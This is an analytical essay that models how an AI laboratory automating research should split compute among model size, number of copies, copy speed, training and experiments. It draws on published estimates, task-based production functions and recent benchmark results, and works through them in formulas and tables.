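Davidson and Houlden convert capability into copies more directly. In their model, "software" doubles when a laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same compute, or when any other improvement speeds up research equally. If a laboratory doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute, small machine-learning experiments suggest that the improvement is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They give more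 weight to the experiments and settle on 2, which means that one copy of the new model does as much as four copies of the old one.

Half a doubling of that comes only from better algorithms. If a laboratory instead doubles effective compute with more chips, its model is about 1.4 times as large, and the same inference budget runs only 71% as many copies. Subtracting the half doubling leaves 1.5 doublings, with a range of 1.2 to 2. This is the same quantity as Epoch AI's c, measured in compute.

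A model twice as large takes four times the training compute, or two doublings. Each doubling of training compute is worth two doublings of the number of copies, so one copy of the larger model replaces 16 copies of the smaller one. At λ = 0.6, 16 times as many copies produce 5.3 times the labor, so γ is 2.4.

The assumptions behind this conversion imply that ten times the effective training compute makes AI researchers' progress four times as fast. Davidson later made a second estimate from a survey about replacing median researchers with top ones and from Greenblatt's view of how much effective compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones. That estimate was only 2.2 times as fast, and Davidson concluded that the original figure may have given capability too much weight.

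In Davidson and Houlden's model, the exponent on copies is 0.3, so a fourfold speed-up has the same effect as about 100 times as many copies, and a 2.2-fold speed-up has the same effect as about 14 times as many. These speed-ups are equivalent to 2.0 and 1.1 doublings of copies, respectively, per doubling of effective training compute.

| Estimate | Speed-up from tenfold training compute | Doublings of copies per doubling of training compute | γ | Change in labor from doubling model size |
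|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's median | 4 times | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 times |
| Davidson's later check | 2.2 times | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 times |

The last two columns were calculated for this comparison and assume that training compute grows as the square of model size. The last column also includes the simple model's speed penalty at λ = 0.6. The larger model is better on both estimates, but doubling its size gives a threefold gain on one and only a 50% gain on the other. If the gain is only 50%, a modest error elsewhere in the calculation could remove most of it.

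*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects that smarter AI researchers will often outperform twice as many of the old kind. It notes that people who use AI mostly choose models close to the frontier. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because users spend time writing instructions and correcting mistakes, and a better model saves some of that time. If AI systems do the checking themselves, that part of the advantage becomes a saving in compute instead of human time, and can be counted with the rest of the compute.

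A laboratory can't always convert one kind of gain into another. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* forecasts that a millionfold increase in effective compute will make copies four times as fast, a thousand times as numerous and much more capable. It predicts eight tenfold steps in capability, measured by rank among human experts, where one step is the move from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best. This mixture is a forecast of what better algorithms will make available. Some algorithmic advances only reduce the compute needed to run a model or make it faster, so a laboratory would end up with more copies and more speed even if it wanted only capability.

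### What size to train

In the comparisons so far, the larger model was trained with more compute. A laboratory with a fixed training budget must instead train a larger model on less text. For each budget, one model size gives the highest capability, and slightly larger or smaller models are almost as capable. At that size, the elasticity of capability to size, with training compute held fixed, is therefore zero, which is below every threshold in this section.

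A laboratory that plans to run many copies should therefore train a smaller model than the most capable one its budget allows. A slightly smaller model loses almost no capability, and the laboratory can run more copies of it at a higher speed. As the laboratory shrinks the model further, each reduction in size sacrifices more capability, and it should stop when the elasticity reaches the threshold, which is 0.82 in the simple model at λ = 0.6. This choice has an interior optimum, unlike the choice among models that are already trained.

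*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a related case, in which a developer wants a model of a given quality with the least total compute for training and use. A developer who expected users to need 2 trillion tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. This would achieve the same quality with 17% less total compute. Distillation, in which a laboratory trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, also adds to the training compute and reduces the compute needed to run the result.

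These results are consistent with the advantage of larger models among those already trained, because a laboratory that has both a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model has usually used far more compute to train the larger one. With equal training compute, the smaller model might well be the better researcher per chip.

If the laboratory can also move chips between training and inference, the two share one compute budget, which should be divided in proportion to the exponents. Under Epoch AI's formula, training should get c/(1 + c) of a model's lifetime compute. The values of c in the table of techniques run from 0.58 to 2, so training's share is between 37% and 67%. The parallelization exponent doesn't affect this share, because duplicated work reduces the returns to both uses by the same proportion. The simple model's penalty for slower copies has a small effect, lowering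 the best training share from 50% to 45% at c = 1 and λ = 0.6.

### Does each step in size multiply research or add to it?

The values of γ above assume that a given percentage increase in size raises a copy's work by a fixed percentage, whatever the model's starting size. Under this assumption, the laboratory should run the largest model it has whenever γ is above the threshold. The answer changes if each doubling of size instead adds a fixed amount of useful work.

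Cunningham and colleagues report that capability scores rise close to linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. This doesn't show whether a point multiplies the research that a copy does or adds to it. They assume that it multiplies, since they use C^g with C as an exponential function of the score.

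Suppose instead that it adds. Let m₀ be the size at which a model just begins to be useful for research, and let the work of a copy be proportional to ln(m/m₀). If the threshold for γ is θ, labor is proportional to

ln(m/m₀) / m^θ

The elasticity of the logarithm is 1/ln(m/m₀), which falls as the model grows. The best size is the one at which it equals θ:

m = m₀ · e^(1/θ)

The best model is 3.4 times the size of the smallest useful one when θ = 0.82, and 5.3 times when θ = 0.6, which applies to a laboratory that can ignore the speed penalty. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a laboratory with more compute should run more copies of the same model. The best size also doesn't depend on how much research each point adds.

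The table compares the two assumptions at λ = 0.6, with the simple model's speed penalty and the same inference compute in every row. Labor at the first size is set to 1 in both columns. The multiplying case uses a γ of 1.4, from Davidson's lower estimate.

| Size, relative to the smallest useful model | Labor if each step adds | Labor if each step multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.4 | 1.14 | 1.4 |
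| 10 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 9.6 |

The assumptions give similar answers between the first two rows, so a laboratory could use either there. At 100 times the minimum size, their answers differ by a factor of about 36. An experiment that compared only two models of similar size could easily fail to distinguish the assumptions.

Differences between people suggest that small gains in capability can produce large gains in research output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the best researchers in some fields get hundreds of times as much done as their peers, although their brains are not much larger and their schooling was not much longer. That claim rests mainly on citations, which probably exaggerate the differences because papers that are already well known attract more citations. Recent AI progress suggests that the returns to capability may even be increasing.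 Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. However, GPT-1 and GPT-2 were too weak to help with research, so the comparison mostly shows that there is a minimum useful size.

A laboratory could test this with at least three of its own models, each larger than the last by the same factor and all trained in the same way. It would give each model the same research tasks and the same inference compute. If the largest beat the middle one by the same ratio as the middle one beat the smallest, the laboratory would have good reason to try a still larger model. If the ratio shrank, the laboratory could use the three results to make a first estimate of the size at which to stop.

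## What if no number of weaker copies can replace a stronger model?

The labor formula, with γ = 1.4 and λ = 0.6, implies that about 46,000 copies of a model a hundredth the size would do as much research as one copy of the full-sized model. Tadepalli's comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford makes this look implausible. If a weak model can't do some of the research at all, running more copies won't get it done, and the best model size depends on how much of the work each size can do.

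### Pricing capability in copies

Davidson replies to this objection that we can compare an average researcher with a slightly better one, find how many extra average researchers would be worth as much, and repeat the step until we reach a genius. We then don't need to compare a crowd of average researchers with the genius directly.

In Davidson's example, raising researcher productivity by one standard deviation or tripling the number of researchers would each make progress 1.5 times as fast. Between five and six such steps make progress ten times as fast, which in the model is equivalent to having about 510 times as many researchers. Davidson accepts that a real workforce of average people might never achieve a tenfold speed-up, however large it was. But the model treats copies as useful without limit only because most of its "copies" represent greater capability, and the two unrealistic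 assumptions should roughly cancel.

This works for forecasting how much faster research becomes as models improve, provided that each step is worth as much as the last. It doesn't work for a laboratory choosing between the genius and the 510 copies, because the laboratory would actually have to run those copies. A laboratory can therefore rely on the exchange rate for small changes to its current split, but not for large ones. Each step might also be worth more than the last, because an AI system more capable than any earlier researcher could find ideas that nobody else could. Davidson agrees that this could make returns higher above the human range than within it.

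In tests on search and coding, a small model fell further behind a large one when the tasks were longer. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed experts on 753 tasks and gave the same tasks to four sizes of the Qwen3 model. On tasks that take a person up to six seconds, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored about 90% as high as the largest, with 32 billion. On tasks that take roughly 12 minutes to an hour, it scored 25% as high in search and 17% as high in coding.

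On the hardest coding tasks, the large model solved 22.8% and the small one about 4%. The small model costs a seventh as much per token, so a lab could buy seven attempts from it for the price of one from the large model. The average score doesn't show whether the extra attempts would help. If the small model has an independent 4% chance on every task, seven attempts would solve about 24% of them, about as many as the large model solves. If it always solves the same 4%, the extra attempts add nothing.

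Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly on a set of real software issues. One attempt solved 67% of them. Eight attempts included a correct solution for 79%, and an automatic selection procedure picked a correct one for 76.4%. If every attempt had an independent 67% chance of solving each issue, eight attempts would have solved practically all of them. Most of the remaining 21% must therefore be much harder for this model than average. Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe blind spots that no amount of further sampling removes.

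### Tasks that only humans can do

Tadepalli replaces the single index with a model in which research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of these tasks, and human researchers can do any of them. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61, so extra work on one task is a poor replacement for missing work on another.

Let H be the number of human researchers (Tadepalli writes L, which already stands for effective labor here). Let X be the amount of AI labor, measured in researcher-equivalents on the tasks that AI can do. If the laboratory divides both as well as possible, research output is

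R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula holds when α is at most X/(H + X). Above that point, AI labor is spread so thinly that some humans return to tasks that AI could do, and output is H + X.

Because σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, and the first term shrinks toward zero as AI labor grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of

H · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

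At σ = 0.61, the outer exponent is −2.56. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is 5.9 times what the humans could do alone. A factor of 2 comes from the humans concentrating on the other half. The remaining factor of about 3 comes from abundant AI work partly making up for scarce human work.

The next table applies the formula to several combinations. Output is relative to the humans working alone.

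| AI labor per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 23 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 31 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 35 | 366 |

In the first column, multiplying AI labor by a hundred raises output by only 36%. In the top row, going from 75% to 90% of tasks adds little, because there isn't enough AI labor to do the extra tasks well. Each input helps most when the laboratory has plenty of the other. Cunningham and colleagues also note that slow growth in inference compute could limit the benefit of greater capability, but their formula for AI labor, a product of powers, has no such limit.

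Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. This requires the returns to research on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the capability ceiling about three and a half times. The estimated return is only 1.07 for efficiency, which is the work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations.

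These returns describe how algorithms improve over time and don't show how to divide a fixed budget. But if the estimates are right, the ceiling will rise faster than the supply of AI labor, and labs will have increasing reason to choose more copies over larger models.

The least well-supported number in the model is σ. Tadepalli writes that no estimate of it exists and uses 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli's model also only partly removes the original objection. In it, many poor attempts at a single task still add up to one excellent one, and an AI system with better research judgment than any human counts only as a more efficient way of doing what humans already do.

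### The best size when tasks are out of reach

Tadepalli doesn't choose a model size, but the formula can do so with two more assumptions, and the calculations from here on are not Tadepalli's. The first assumption is that the share of tasks beyond a model's reach falls with its size:

1 − α = m^(−u)

Here m is a model's size relative to the smallest model useful for research. With u = 0.5, a model with m = 4 can do half of the tasks and one with m = 100 can do 90%. The second assumption is that AI labor, X, is inversely proportional to m, so X = Z/m, where Z is inference compute, measured as the number of researcher-equivalents it would supply at the smallest useful size.

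A larger model now lowers the supply of AI labor and raises the ceiling. For each human researcher, the supply is Z/m and the ceiling is m^(u/(1−σ)), which is m^1.28 for u = 0.5. Output can't rise far above either of them, so the best size is close to the point where they are equal:

m = Z^(1/(1 + u/(1−σ)))

With u = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, this is about Z^0.44. For large budgets, the exact optimum is 1.19 times this. The table gives the best sizes from the full formula.

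| Z per human researcher | Best size | Tasks AI can do | AI labor per human | Output relative to humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 68% | 10 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 80% | 38 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 88% | 140 | 72 |
| 100,000 | 190 | 93% | 530 | 245 |

A lab that gets ten times the compute should use a model about 2.7 times as large and have 3.7 times as much AI labor. With constant exponents, it should instead use its largest model at every budget. If each step in size adds a fixed amount of work, the best size doesn't depend on the budget.

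The optimal model size lies between the extremes because the effect of making the model larger depends on its current size. When the model is small, human-only tasks limit research, so output follows the ceiling, and making the model 1% larger raises output by up to 1.28%. When the model is very large, the supply of AI labor limits output, and making the model 1% larger reduces output by almost 1%. At the optimum the effect is zero, whereas with constant exponents it is the same at every size.

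At a Z of 10,000, using a model half or twice the best size lowers output by about 19%. Output falls from 72 at the best size to 12 with a model ten times too small, and to 15 with one ten times too large. A laboratory can therefore miss the best size by a factor of two without much harm, but models that are far too small or far too large do much worse.

The value of 0.5 for u is an assumption, and Tadepalli's data suggest a higher one. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It has grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023 (1.93 log points). Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better algorithms, which leaves 54% for training compute, which has grown 4.5-fold a year. One percent more training compute therefore lengthens the horizon by about 0.7%, and each 1% increase in the horizon removes 1.31% of the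 work still out of reach. If training compute grows as the square of model size, u is about 1.8.

At that value, the best size grows only as Z^0.18, or 1.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. It grows more slowly because a given increase in size now raises the ceiling more, so the laboratory needs a smaller increase to keep the ceiling level with its AI labor. The exponent is also sensitive to σ. With u = 0.5, it is 0.67 at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for σ and 0.25 at the top. In every case, the laboratory should spend part of any new compute on size and part on more AI labor.

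The rule also holds only if some work is left for humans. Tadepalli warns that the model is unsuited to fully automated research. If one AI model can do every task, and a larger one would do them no better, extra size only reduces the number of copies. The laboratory should then use the smallest AI model that can do every task.

### When to mix model sizes

So far we have assumed that the laboratory runs a single model, but it could run several at once. The better choice again depends on whether copies of different sizes can replace each other.

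Suppose that enough weaker copies can replace a stronger model. If a large copy uses ten times as much compute as a small one and does 15 times as much of the same work, each unit of compute does 50% more work in large copies, so the laboratory should run only large copies. If the large copy does only eight times as much, the laboratory should run only small ones. The output of a mixture always falls between that of using all large copies and that of using all small ones. A λ below 1 doesn't change this if it applies to the total amount of work, because a larger total still gives more research.

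Suppose research needs equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and small copies can do only the easy ones. A large copy uses 10 units of compute per task, and a small copy uses one. Small copies alone can't complete any pair of one easy and one hard task, while large copies alone use 20 units per pair. If small copies do the easy tasks, each pair takes 11 units, so the same budget completes 82% more pairs.

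We can use the task model to roughly estimate how much this matters. The next table again uses Z = 10,000, with u = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, and assumes that each task goes to the smallest available model that can do it.

| Models in use | Best sizes | Tasks AI can do | Output relative to humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 88% | 72 |
| Two | about 13 and 220 | 93% | 185 |
| Every size | up to about 1,700 | 98% | 710 |

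With two models, output rises 2.6-fold. The small one does 72% of tasks, and the large one does 21% but uses nearly half of the AI compute. The large model is three times the size of the best single model, because the small one handles the easy tasks. These gains are an upper limit, since the calculation assumes that the laboratory knows how hard each task is, loses nothing when it hands tasks over, and already has the models it wants.

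Mixing large and small models can also save time. Greenblatt has suggested that combining a smart but slow system with a fast but less capable one could come close to a system that is both smart and fast. In Erdil's simple model of inference speed, an AI a tenth the size can run at most 3.6 times as fast. If half of the steps in a piece of research are easy and a small AI does them at that speed, the whole sequence finishes about 1.6 times as fast.

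### Teams of large and small models

Several groups built mixed teams of this kind in 2026. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) describes a system in which a strong model leads each task and gives searches, file reading and test runs to a small one. In the main tests, the leader was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks alone, at $2.11 per task. With a helper of 27 billion parameters, it also solved 29, at a total of $0.81 per task. With a helper of 2 billion parameters, it solved 30, although that helper solved none of the 30 tasks it tried alone.

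The division of work mattered a lot. Gu and Lin told the leader to make all code changes itself. Without that instruction, the team with the 2-billion-parameter helper solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than the leader alone. The instruction also produced much of the saving, since the leader's cost still fell by 40% when it followed the instruction but used copies of itself as helpers. In that setup, it solved 34 tasks.

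The team with the larger helper took a median of 38 minutes per task, compared with 25 for the leader alone. Gu and Lin attribute the delay mainly to the hardware that ran the small model. A laboratory would get the time saving that Greenblatt suggests only if its small models ran on fast hardware and didn't need many more steps.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) varied the work the cheap models did. Their agents had to rebuild 200 programs, each from a working copy whose code they couldn't see. The leader was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the helpers were either more copies of Sol or copies of Luna, a much cheaper model from the same family.

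Luna helpers that explored the program and planned the work produced 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team achieved, for 13.9% of the added cost. Luna helpers that wrote code lowered the score below what Sol achieved alone. A team with 16 Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less, though this was a single run. Planning was the most useful job here because the agents had to discover what each program did. On a second benchmark, which supplied an outline of the code, helpers were most useful for writing the code.

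Samway and colleagues found that a cheap team could not make up for a weak leader. When they put Terra, a model between Luna and Sol, in charge of Luna helpers, the team scored 10.3% lower than Sol did alone. This result fits the task model, in which more labor on easy tasks can't raise output past the limit that hard tasks set. It is weaker evidence about compute, because the comparison is in dollars and prices need not follow model size.

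Results from automated research are mixed so far. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an advisor chooses experiments and several workers carry them out. With GPT-5.5 as the advisor and a $100 budget, GPT-5.4 mini workers scored 20.88 on rewriting the program Git in another programming language, while GPT-5.5 workers scored 19.68. The stronger workers did better on speeding up low-level chip code. Most configurations in the paper had a single run, so the 1.2-point gap on the Git task could easily be chance.

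Still, cheap workers wrote the code here and did reasonably well, whereas they did harm in the experiments of Samway and colleagues. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues score every candidate automatically and keep only those that improve on earlier ones, so bad code wastes little more than the tokens used to write it. A leader that has to fit a helper's code into a larger program may put more effort into repairing it than the helper saved.

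A laboratory also has to know which tasks are easy. Alazraki and colleagues had each of four models write a short plan for every task, then assigned the task using a scoring rule that weighed the plan's expected quality against its cost. This mixture cost 35% less than the largest model alone and solved slightly more tasks (67.3% versus 63.8% in search, and 61.1% versus 58.4% in coding). A simpler method tried cheap models first and moved up whenever a checker judged an answer wrong. It cost more than the largest model alone and solved fewer tasks, because the checker often misjudged long pieces of work.

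## Does scarce compute for experiments change the split?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that compute for experiments is fixed and doesn't affect the best split. This is correct as long as copies, speed and size affect progress only through the amount of research labor they produce. But speed is less valuable if fast copies have to wait for experiments, and size is more valuable if a more capable model learns more from each experiment.

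### Why the best mix usually stays the same

Let E be experiment compute, and suppose that progress depends on labor, experiments and existing ideas:

dA/dt = G(L, E, A)

The only assumption about G is that it rises with labor, L. Changing how a fixed inference budget is divided doesn't affect E or A, so a division that gives more labor gives faster progress. The best mix is therefore the one that maximizes L, whatever the shape of G.

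The same result holds for small changes. Let ε be the percentage rise in progress from one percent more labor. Scarce compute for experiments lowers ε, but ε multiplies λ, μ and γ alike, so their ranking stays the same. If ε falls to zero, every mix that supplies enough labor is equally good.

Whitfill and Wu use a production function of this kind:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(E, L)^λ

F = [δ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−δ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

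F is total research effort, θ is a constant, and δ sets the weight of experiments (γ in Whitfill and Wu). Their λ applies to labor and experiments together, so it doesn't distinguish copies from speed.

The next table puts the earlier budget of 100,000 into F, with a λ of 0.5 on copies and no further penalty on F. It uses a δ of 0.5, and labor and experiments are assumed to be in balance in the middle column. Whitfill and Wu did not do this calculation.

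| σ | 100,000 copies at human speed | 10,000 copies at 10 times human speed | 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.78 |
| 2.58 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.96 |

The fastest copies are best in every row, but the gain from switching to them varies widely. When labor and experiments are poor substitutes, a lab that already has enough labor gains only 8%.

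### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. They assume that each company buys the cheapest combination of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, such a company buys more compute per employee, and the size of the response reveals σ:

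ln(research compute / employees) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labor and compute would be good substitutes, so a lab short of compute for experiments could make up for much of the shortage with more labor.

In an alternative version, the input is the number of experiments that a company can run near the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor would be useless without extra experiments.

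The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the size of frontier models grew. Companies bought much more compute per employee as it got cheaper, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without such experiments.

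The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only 10% of R&D compute and experiments used the rest. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

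The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. But a laboratory needs σ to choose between copies, speed and size only if experiments affect them differently.

### Queues and long runs

Most of the five AI researchers Forethought interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on faster progress. One said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute. Long runs and backlogs both keep copies waiting, but they affect the choice between more copies and faster ones differently.

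A simple mathematical model, built for this comparison, shows the difference. Each copy thinks about an experiment, runs it and then starts on the next. The thinking takes t hours at human speed, so a copy that thinks s times as fast takes t/s hours.

Suppose that chips are the problem. Each experiment needs e chip-hours, the copies share E chips equally, and an experiment finishes sooner if it gets more chips. With N copies, each run takes eN/E hours. Together the copies complete

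N / (t/s + eN/E) = 1 / (t/(N·s) + e/E)

experiments per hour. The right-hand side depends on N and s only through their product, so the shortage of chips affects fast copies and numerous copies equally.

Suppose instead that every run takes h hours, however many chips it gets, because its steps have to happen in order. The copies then complete N/(t/s + h) experiments per hour. More copies still help, but as in Amdahl's law, more speed helps less and less, because it doesn't reduce h.

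The table compares the two cases for the same total amount of thinking. Each experiment needs ten hours of thought at human speed. The scarce chips can run at most 100 experiments an hour.

| Copies and speed | Experiments per hour if chips are scarce | Experiments per hour if every run takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at human speed | 50 | 91 |
| 100 at 10 times human speed | 50 | 50 |
| 10 at 100 times human speed | 50 | 9 |

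The model doesn't account for experiments that duplicate each other. If some do, a shortage of chips is a reason to run fewer copies, because duplicate experiments waste scarce chips as well as the copies' thinking. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments that each need 1,000 chip-hours and take at least five hours. It can run 50 at once at full speed, with 200 chips each. If it runs 100 at once, it still completes ten an hour, but each takes ten hours, so a copy learns from its results half as often. The laboratory should therefore have just enough copies to keep 50 experiments running.

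Real experiments vary in length, so the best speed can vary between projects. Forethought's researchers said that in small experiments, people spend most of their time writing the code. Fast copies would be most useful for those experiments, while a copy that supervises a week-long training run can be slow. But some methods work only at large scale, so a lab can't replace all its long runs with short ones.

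### Better judgment as a substitute for experiments

A more capable model can also choose better experiments, which makes the same chips more productive. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One thought near-perfect experiment design wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do, while another expected experiments to go two to five times as fast.

The AI Futures Project includes this effect in a forecasting model, which it describes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model separates coding from research taste, which is the ability to set good research directions, select experiments and learn from them. It calculates research effort in three steps:

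1. It adds up the coding labor of people and AI systems and raises the total to a power of about 0.5, to allow for the limits of parallel work.
2. It combines the result with experiment compute to get experiment throughput. The elasticity of substitution is about 0.87, so the two are mild complements.
3. It multiplies throughput by research taste.

In short,

research effort = taste × X(coding labor^0.5, experiment compute)

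where X is throughput. (Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65.) The model has no separate term for speed, so the exponent of 0.5 applies to all coding labor.

Extra copies raise only the coding labor inside X. A larger model raises coding labor too, but it also raises taste, which is outside X. Let τ be the percentage rise in taste from a one percent larger model. One percent more size then adds εγ + τ percent to research effort, and one percent more copies adds ελ percent. If size doesn't affect speed and compute per token is proportional to size, the larger model is the better choice when

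γ + τ/ε > λ

This derivation extends the AI Futures Model, which doesn't optimize model size. The separation result fails here because ε no longer cancels. When scarce compute for experiments lowers ε, copies become less valuable but taste doesn't. For example, if τ is 0.2 (a made-up value), taste adds 0.4 to γ when ε is 0.5, and 2 when ε is 0.1.

The AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. To get the same gain from coding labor, a laboratory would need about 190 times as many copies if ε stayed at 0.5, but it would need even more because ε falls as labor becomes abundant. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* likewise concludes that coding improvements matter less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck.

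The same source mentions that the model leaves out a laboratory's ability to move to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments once it has a vast amount of labor. This would keep ε higher than the model predicts, so copies and speed would keep more of their value.

### Measuring research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure one part of research taste directly. They gave AI models eight new research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and carried out the experiments, so the tested model's coding ability did not affect its score.

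Each run could last up to 120 hours and use one H100 chip for up to 40 of them. Time spent thinking didn't count toward the 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best attempt was the baseline.

Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Of the 20 models they tested, GPT-4 had the lowest reported multiplier (0.03) and Claude Opus 5.5 the highest (2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

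The quality of the final results, ignoring the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no such acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for submissions with a component not already in the literature and found none. The problems they used are small and easy to score. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers fell by roughly half, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

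TasteVal results give a rough estimate of the value of model size. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the multiplier doubled for every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before December 2025, and for every 4.6 points after. Doubling a model's size quadruples its training compute, which adds about 9 index points under the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use. The larger model would therefore get as much from its experiments as the smaller one would from 1.5 times the experiment compute at the older rate, or 3.9 times at the newer one. These figures correspond to elasticities of about 0.57 and 1.96 with respect to model size.

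Multiplying experiment compute is worth less than multiplying all of throughput by the same factor. If labor and experiments each have an exponent of 0.5, the taste gain lowers the threshold for γ by exactly these elasticities. At λ = 0.6, with the slowdown of larger models included, the threshold was 0.82. It falls to 0.25 at the older rate. At the newer rate it falls below zero, so a larger model would be worth having even if it produced no more labor per copy. But the trend across releases includes better training methods as well as more compute, so a larger model trained with the same methods might gain less.

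### Thinking while an experiment runs

A copy can also improve its judgment by thinking longer. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth version, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On the six problems they used for this comparison, the compute multiplier rose with the number of tokens across all four versions.

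The fourth version needed about 28% less experiment compute than the third to reach the same score, but its runs cost 53% more in total. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from a 14% loss in efficiency to a 118% gain, so the true effect could be zero. The model did work differently in the transcripts: it often predicted numerical results, wrote down conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely.

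Fast copies can therefore make some use of waiting time, but they may not need much speed to do so. At human speed, a copy takes a little over four hours to produce 200,000 tokens. Even a slow copy can produce that many during an overnight run, so extra speed helps only if the copy can make good use of many more. To produce 200,000 tokens during a ten-minute run, a copy would need about 25 times human speed.

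Extra tokens also come from the inference budget, so a laboratory that wants more thought per experiment has to run fewer copies, run fewer experiments or take chips from another use.

### Dividing compute between inference and experiments

Chips that run AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so inference and experiments share one compute budget. As with training and inference, the best split usually gives some compute to each. To find it, the laboratory first works out the best mix of copies, speed and size for each possible inference budget, and how much labor that mix produces. It then chooses the inference budget.

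Davidson and Houlden give labor and experiments an exponent of 0.5 each. Suppose copies already run at their top speed and the laboratory has no larger model, so more inference compute can only add copies. If λ = 0.6, the exponent on inference compute is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and inference should get 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, of the compute split between inference and experiments. If the laboratory could still use more compute to run copies faster, with a = 1, inference should get half.

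In Dean's forecast for 2027, inference gets only 15% of the compute it shares with experiments. That split would be optimal at λ = 0.6 only if labor's exponent were about 0.22 instead of 0.5. The laboratory in the forecast might be using too little inference, or labor might matter less than Davidson and Houlden assume.

The best split of compute between inference and experiments depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. Suppose a laboratory's best split is half and half, and better algorithms then let the same chips do ten times as much research labor. If labor is proportional to inference compute, the best ratio of inference to experiments changes by a factor of 10^(σ−1).

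| σ | Source of the value | Best inference share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments (rounded) | 9% |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Model | 42% |
| 1 | Constant exponents | 50% |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, total research compute | 97% |

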